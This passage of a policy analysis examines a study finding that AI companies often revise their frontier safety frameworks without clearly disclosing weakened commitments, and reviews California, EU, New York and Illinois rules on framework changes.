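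Naver's figures are the least reliable because the comparison used only the English summary page for the 2024 framework. By that comparison, the company announced 7 of its 24 changes, partly announced 11 and made 6 silently. Naver's corporate website also has an English PDF, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024), whose table of contents runs to page 8. Checking the 2026 text against that PDF could help show whether the nine commitments Zhu counts as additions are new.

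The rates of silent revision also vary by subject. The strict rate was highest for changes to governance, such as who approves a decision, at 78 percent, and lowest for changes to the range of risks that companies test for, at 46 percent.

Changes to thresholds and to the events that trigger a test had a strict rate of 60 percent but a lenient rate of 18 percent. Companies usually said they had changed these rules but often didn't say in which direction. Google's "sharpened" research threshold is one example.

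### Additions and sections

Of the 252 changes that companies did not fully announce, 94 added new commitments and 28 strengthened existing ones. The other 130, about half, weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it elsewhere.

Excluding additions would raise both rates slightly, the strict rate to 66 percent and the lenient rate to 32 percent.

The unit of counting matters more, because dividing the same text into more commitments can make a company look less open. Suppose a company loosens three promises about outside testing in one section, and its changelog says only "revised our approach to outside testing". Counting by commitment gives three partly announced changes, but counting by section gives one.

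To test this, Zhu grouped the changes into 170 sections. The strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. But this method favors the companies, because it counts a section as announced if the company announced any one change in it. If a section counts as undisclosed when the company left more than half of its changes unannounced, the strict rate is 58 percent.

The 64 percent figure is more relevant to someone who cares about a particular promise, because a changelog that mentions only a neighbouring promise doesn't help them. Someone who just wants to know which parts of the document to reread can use the 49 percent figure.

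### Long accounts, lists and redlines

Revisions with longer accounts did not clearly have lower strict rates. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy and had a strict rate of 67 percent, while Google wrote 358 words about version 3.1 of its framework and had the lowest rate. Across the eight revisions, the correlation between account length and strict rate was only -0.24, where -1 would mean that longer accounts always came with lower rates.

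Anthropic's long account mainly gave its reasons for changing its approach, which did little to identify the individual changes.

The number of separate items in an account had a stronger correlation with the strict rate, at -0.58. Zhu concludes that companies disclose more when they list changes one by one, and proposes requiring such lists by law. The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only eight revisions, the correlation would have to be about -0.74 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. It also weakens to -0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes.

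Microsoft's revision and Google's version 3.1 were similar in size, and both changelogs had six items, but the strict rates were 86 and 48 percent respectively. Microsoft used phrases such as "adjusting the cadence" in its changelog, without giving the direction of the change. Google mostly described new and stronger commitments, and didn't fully announce any of the six changes that loosened its framework. So a changelog helps only if the company specifies in each item what changed and in which direction.

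Zhu also compared the five revisions with itemised changelogs, which had a strict rate of 61 percent, with the three that companies described only in prose, which had a rate of 70 percent. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu recalculated it for all 56 ways of choosing three of the eight revisions. About an eighth of these choices gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.13), so the format of the account may have made no difference.

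Zhu treats every change in a redlined revision as disclosed, because the redline marks every edit, so these revisions have a rate of zero. Without the redline, Anthropic's version 3.1, the only redlined revision the study traced, would have had a strict rate of 40 percent and a lenient rate of 20 percent.

This treatment is somewhat lenient toward redlines, since elsewhere in the study a company has to state the direction of a change to get full credit. Anyone can also produce much the same document with free software if both versions are online. A zero means the company published a complete comparison, but it may not have told readers which changes mattered.

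### How many changes were weakenings

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework.

This result is fairly robust. Leaving out any one company gives a figure between 67 and 78 percent, and leaving out Anthropic gives the lowest. Counting mixed changes as weakenings raises the total, but weakenings would still make up 58 percent if every mixed change counted as a strengthening. Weakenings were a minority in only three of the twelve revisions: Google's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's of December 2025.

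More importantly, the 75 percent figure excludes new commitments. Of all 480 material changes, 230 loosened the frameworks and 250 strengthened them or added to them.

The near balance between those totals is not very reassuring, though, because each change counts once regardless of its importance, and 57 of the new commitments came from Meta's 2026 revision alone.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its reviewers graded companies on their safety practices in July 2026. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

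A company can do this while improving in other ways, as Meta did. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the same index. Zhu also found that Meta's latest revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened.

### Whether weakenings were harder to see

The study's most serious charge is that companies disclosed weakenings less clearly than improvements. These are the figures for the eight revisions with an account:

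| Change to a commitment | Total | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 57 | 69 | 61 |
| Strengthened | 54 | 26 | 12 | 16 |
| Added | 151 | 57 | 53 | 41 |

On the strict reading, companies failed to fully announce 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. A gap this large would be unlikely if the direction of the change made no difference (p = 0.022). On the lenient reading, the rates are 33 and 30 percent (p = 0.74). Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but they were more likely to describe a weakening vaguely than a strengthening.

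The test also treats every change as independent evidence, but the same few people may write a changelog that covers eighty changes, and their habits affect all of them. The 187 weakenings and 54 strengthenings come from only eight accounts, so the p-value understates the uncertainty.

Comparing weakenings with strengthenings within each revision avoids part of this problem. Weakenings had the higher strict rate in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's version 2.0. But some of these results are weak evidence. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the rate was 77 percent for weakenings and 75 percent for strengthenings, and the latter is based on four changes. OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings.

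Much of the overall gap comes from Google, which did not fully announce any of its 23 weakenings but did announce 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without Google's two revisions, the strict rates are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. There is strong evidence that Google described its strengthenings more clearly than its weakenings, but much weaker evidence that the other companies did.

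### How reliable the coding is

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Every quotation was checked against the original documents and was accurate, so any errors are probably in the coding judgements.

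For the November version, the same model coded all 710 rows three more times without access to the earlier labels. For 249 rows, at least one new label differed from the existing one. Zhu re-examined those rows and moved about 80 changes from "silent" to "partly announced".

This is why the lenient rate fell so far, from 53 to 32 percent, before a further review lowered it to 30. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent because it counts silent and partly announced changes together. It is therefore more dependable, although it includes many changes that companies did mention.

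The study measures agreement between coders with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

```
alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)
```

If two coders disagree on 18 percent of cases and would disagree on 50 percent by guessing, alpha is 1 - 0.18 / 0.50, or 0.64. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones.

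Two more models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of fifty rows. Their agreement with the study's labels was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened the policy. On whether the company had announced the change, agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60, based on 33 rows. The coding is therefore more reliable for the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them than for the finding about how many changes companies announced.

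The three repeat runs did better on the announcement question, at about 0.7, but that figure is too high. Zhu had changed many labels after seeing where those runs disagreed, so the final labels were partly based on the runs.

Using Claude models to judge Anthropic's documents is an obvious conflict of interest. Rechecking raised the number of changes counted as announced in Anthropic's version 3.0 from 23 to 28, a larger increase than in any other revision, and lowered its strict rate from 73 to 67 percent. One of the relabelled changes was the removal of the commitment to delete a model's weights.

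This doesn't show that the models favoured Anthropic, because the company's account was by far the longest and so contained more sentences that could plausibly cover a change. But models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders would be. Repeating the exercise with another company's model would be an easy check, and having people code the disputed rows would be better.

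Zhu has published the documents, the codebook, every label and the scripts, so others could redo the count. No independent recount or detailed reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Specialised staff or selective publicity

Zhu takes two possible explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is "structural secrecy", which Diane Vaughan described in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing the whole. In an AI company, the people who write the changelog may know which changes they intended but miss edits that colleagues made elsewhere. This would leave gaps in the changelog, but there is no obvious reason why those gaps would involve weakenings more often than strengthenings.

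The other explanation draws on work by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and by Nils Brunsson, on organisations that show outsiders a formal structure that doesn't match what they do. Such a company would publicise its new safeguards and say less about the promises it had loosened. Zhu argues that the results help distinguish between the two explanations, because only selective publicity would make weakenings less visible.

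The data fit Vaughan's explanation only partly. Companies left weakenings and strengthenings completely unmentioned at nearly the same rate, much as the explanation would predict. But they partly announced 37 percent of weakenings, compared with 22 percent of strengthenings. In those cases the company mentioned the subject but not the direction of the change, so whoever wrote the account probably knew that something had changed. That makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the omission, though the writer may have known that colleagues had rewritten a section without knowing that a promise in it was now weaker.

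The two explanations could also apply to different companies, or to different changes in the same document. The argument for selective publicity depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", which the coders had trouble drawing consistently.

The same pattern could have innocent explanations. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may be enthusiastic about the new measures. It is also easier to summarise what is in a document than what is missing, so a writer working from the new version might describe a new kind of report and overlook a deleted clause.

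An experiment could test the second possibility without access to any company. Researchers could give two versions of a policy to writers with no stake in it, tell half of them that the newer version was the older one, and ask everyone for a changelog. If these writers also described gains more clearly than losses, no motive would be needed to explain the same pattern in the companies' changelogs.

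## What the law requires when a framework changes

California now regulates how large AI developers revise their safety frameworks, and so does the EU for companies that signed its Code of Practice. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. All of these rules require a company to give some explanation when it changes its framework, but none clearly requires it to list the commitments it changed.

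### California's thirty-day rule

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must each publish a framework on their website, comply with it and review it at least once a year.

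The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. The statute applies the word "material" to the framework as a whole, not to individual commitments as Zhu does, so a company could argue that dropping one promise from a long document isn't a material modification. The law also doesn't require companies to keep the old version online.

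Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company these rules cover. Violations include failing to publish a required document and failing to comply with the company's own framework.

Before 2026, a company that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked its reputation. It now has a legal duty to comply with the framework, so it also risks a lawsuit, but it can avoid that by changing the promise first and publishing a reason. Because it has thirty days to publish, it might act under the new text before outsiders have seen it.

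By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but it doesn't have to consider what counts as a material modification.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as American signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on frameworks.

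Under that chapter, as Zhu summarises it, companies assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They include a changelog with each update, stating how and why the framework changed. They give the update to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, within five business days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also calls for a version number and the date of the change. A signatory that replaced a file under the same version number, as Meta did in 2025, would therefore depart from the Code.

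These rules are stricter than California's, but the public may not benefit much. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks, and only when needed to reduce risks. The AI Office must also follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules when it handles what companies send, so a company could give it a complete changelog that the public never sees.

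The AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A poor changelog would weaken a company's claim to be following the Act, but it would not lead directly to a fine, since the Code is voluntary.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

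The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's sentence on material modifications almost word for word, and its main additions are in other provisions. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California only requires a description of its approach. New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services write regulations. The office may consider additional publication requirements and may have companies send it their frameworks. It could perhaps require companies by regulation to list their changes, without a new law.

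Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require independent audits of these developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

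| Rules | In force | When a framework changes | Maximum penalty | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | New text and justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Changelog with each update; AI Office receives the update within five business days | None under the Code itself | AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules |
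| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General |

The Illinois audits could make revisions easier to check. Auditors will assess whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including the thirty-day rule. They can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. To judge whether a modification was material, an auditor would need the earlier text. But an auditor might still accept a vague justification as compliant, because the law doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs.

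### Why a justification can leave readers in the dark

A justification gives the reason for a revision but may tell readers little about what changed. Microsoft's February 2026 change to its review schedule is a simple example. Microsoft published the second entry in the table below, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Format | Entry | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "We updated this framework to align with regulatory obligations" | Why Microsoft revised the document |
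| Changelog | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | That the schedule changed, and why |
| List of changes | "Framework reviews: every six months before, at least every twelve months now (loosened)" | What changed, and in which direction |

The first entry would arguably satisfy California's rule, and it could cover all 21 material changes in the revision without identifying any of them.

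The EU's requirement to state how a framework changed is more demanding. Zhu thinks a general entry like Microsoft's would satisfy it. That may be too pessimistic, because Microsoft's word "adjusting" barely describes how the schedule changed, and the AI Office could insist on more detail.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. It presented this document as its framework for that law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI has a similar arrangement.

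A company might sensibly keep two documents so that it can describe ambitious plans without risking a penalty each time it falls short. But its best-known promises may then not be legally enforceable. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic can revise the Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the thirty-day rule.

A company's voluntary policy could count as a framework too, because the law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages such risks, whichever document they appear in.

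In the compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. This goes a step beyond California's rule. The changelog, which Zhu reproduces from the July 2026 version, has three entries after the initial one:

| Version | Date | Main changes listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk tiers revised in all four risk categories; early tiers added for harmful manipulation |
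| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Thresholds revised for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Automated research threshold revised again, to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic gives reasons for these changes but doesn't state whether any threshold became easier or harder to reach. For example, it says the March revision was meant to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments".

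When Zhu collected the documents, versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. Readers could see the current risk tiers but couldn't compare them with the ones they had replaced to find the direction of the change.

Readers can partly reconstruct the June and July changes from the redlines Anthropic published when it revised the corresponding thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The March revision is harder to reconstruct. It came six days after version 3.0 of the policy, which had no redline.

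Anthropic may have removed the old texts so that nobody would mistake them for the current one. It could have marked them as superseded instead, and it does keep every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy online. SB 53 doesn't appear to prohibit the removal, but the changelog is much less useful without the old texts.

The two documents can also become inconsistent. Anthropic revised the research threshold in its voluntary policy on 2 April 2026, but the compliance framework's next listed revision came 67 days later. In the meantime, the two documents may have defined the threshold differently, with the older definition in the document written to comply with the law.

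### Did xAI justify its June 2026 revision?

xAI published its latest framework on 30 June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. The revision removed both of the company's numerical limits, so it would be hard to argue that it wasn't material. If the law's rules on large developers applied to xAI, as seems likely, the company had until 30 July to publish a justification.

Zhu found no explanation of the revision from xAI, which suggests that the company didn't publish a justification, though Zhu may have missed one. xAI might also argue that passages in the framework itself explain its new approach. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law.

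xAI signed the EU Code's safety chapter, so it should also have prepared a changelog. It may have given one to the AI Office without publishing it. European officials would then know more about the revision than the Californians SB 53 was meant to inform.

### Disclosure before and after January 2026

If the new law had made companies more open, they should have left fewer changes unannounced after it took effect. Zhu divides the eight revisions that came with an account into those before and after 1 January 2026:

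| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes | 153 | 239 |
| Not fully announced | 60% | 67% |
| Silent | 23% | 35% |

Silent changes did not become less common in the later group, but this is very weak evidence about the law's effect. The earlier group contains one revision each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The later group has no revision from OpenAI and adds Meta, Microsoft and Naver, so the difference between the groups may only reflect which companies revised their frameworks.

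Only Anthropic and Google appear in both groups. Together, they failed to fully announce 61 percent of their changes before January 2026 and 63 percent afterwards. Anthropic's rate rose, while Google's fell. Each period includes only one revision per company, so either shift in rate could be due to the kind of revision rather than the law.

The comparison also omits the five revisions for which Anthropic published redlines, four of which came after January 2026. Including them would make the later period look more open. On the other hand, the comparison omits xAI's June revision too.

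It isn't clear that the law should have lowered these rates, because SB 53 requires a reason for a revision, whereas Zhu measures whether readers can identify each change. A company could comply fully with the law and still have a high rate of silent changes.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company that weakened one promise and removed another would need two entries, even if it had the same reason for both.

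Under the proposal, a redline would also satisfy the duty. This seems too generous, because a redline doesn't indicate the direction of a change, as version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy showed. A short list plus a redline would work better, because the list would direct readers to the important changes and the redline would let them check that the company hadn't left any out.

Companies should also have to keep old versions online. This would cost almost nothing, and outsiders could then compare the versions for themselves even if the company's list of changes was poor.

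The work of writing the list is a reasonable objection, but not a strong one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have needed 86 entries by Zhu's count, but the company had already written about that revision at length, and software can produce the redline. Lawyers would probably spend more time on the list than the policy's writers would, since a misleading entry could break the law. SB 53 already protects statements a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and the same protection could cover honest mistakes in a list.

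Companies and regulators might also disagree about which changes are material. Zhu's reliability checks are mildly encouraging, because the models' ratings agreed closely on materiality and direction, the two judgements a company would have to make. But companies, unlike the models, would have a direct stake in the answers.

A company could also comply in a way that hides important changes. It might publish a redline of a complete rewrite, which would be almost unreadable, or bury one important weakened commitment among eighty trivial entries. Zhu recognises that companies may meet the duty "in form alone". Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to list weakened and removed commitments first.

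The most serious objection is that the duty could discourage specific promises, because loosening one in public is embarrassing. A company that promises to keep a model's dishonesty rate below 50 percent will have to report any increase in that limit, while a company that promises only to keep the risk "acceptable" can lower its standards without changing the policy's wording.

Companies already have a reason to write vague frameworks, because they can face penalties for breaking their own framework and a precise promise is easier to prove broken. A duty to list changes would give them another reason, but it would also show when a company replaced a figure with a vague phrase. It would not help with frameworks that were vague from the start. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" may help with those, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

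To limit the harm, regulators could penalise a company for leaving a change off the list, but not for making the change. A company that found that one of its tests was flawed could then drop it without penalty, as long as it told readers.
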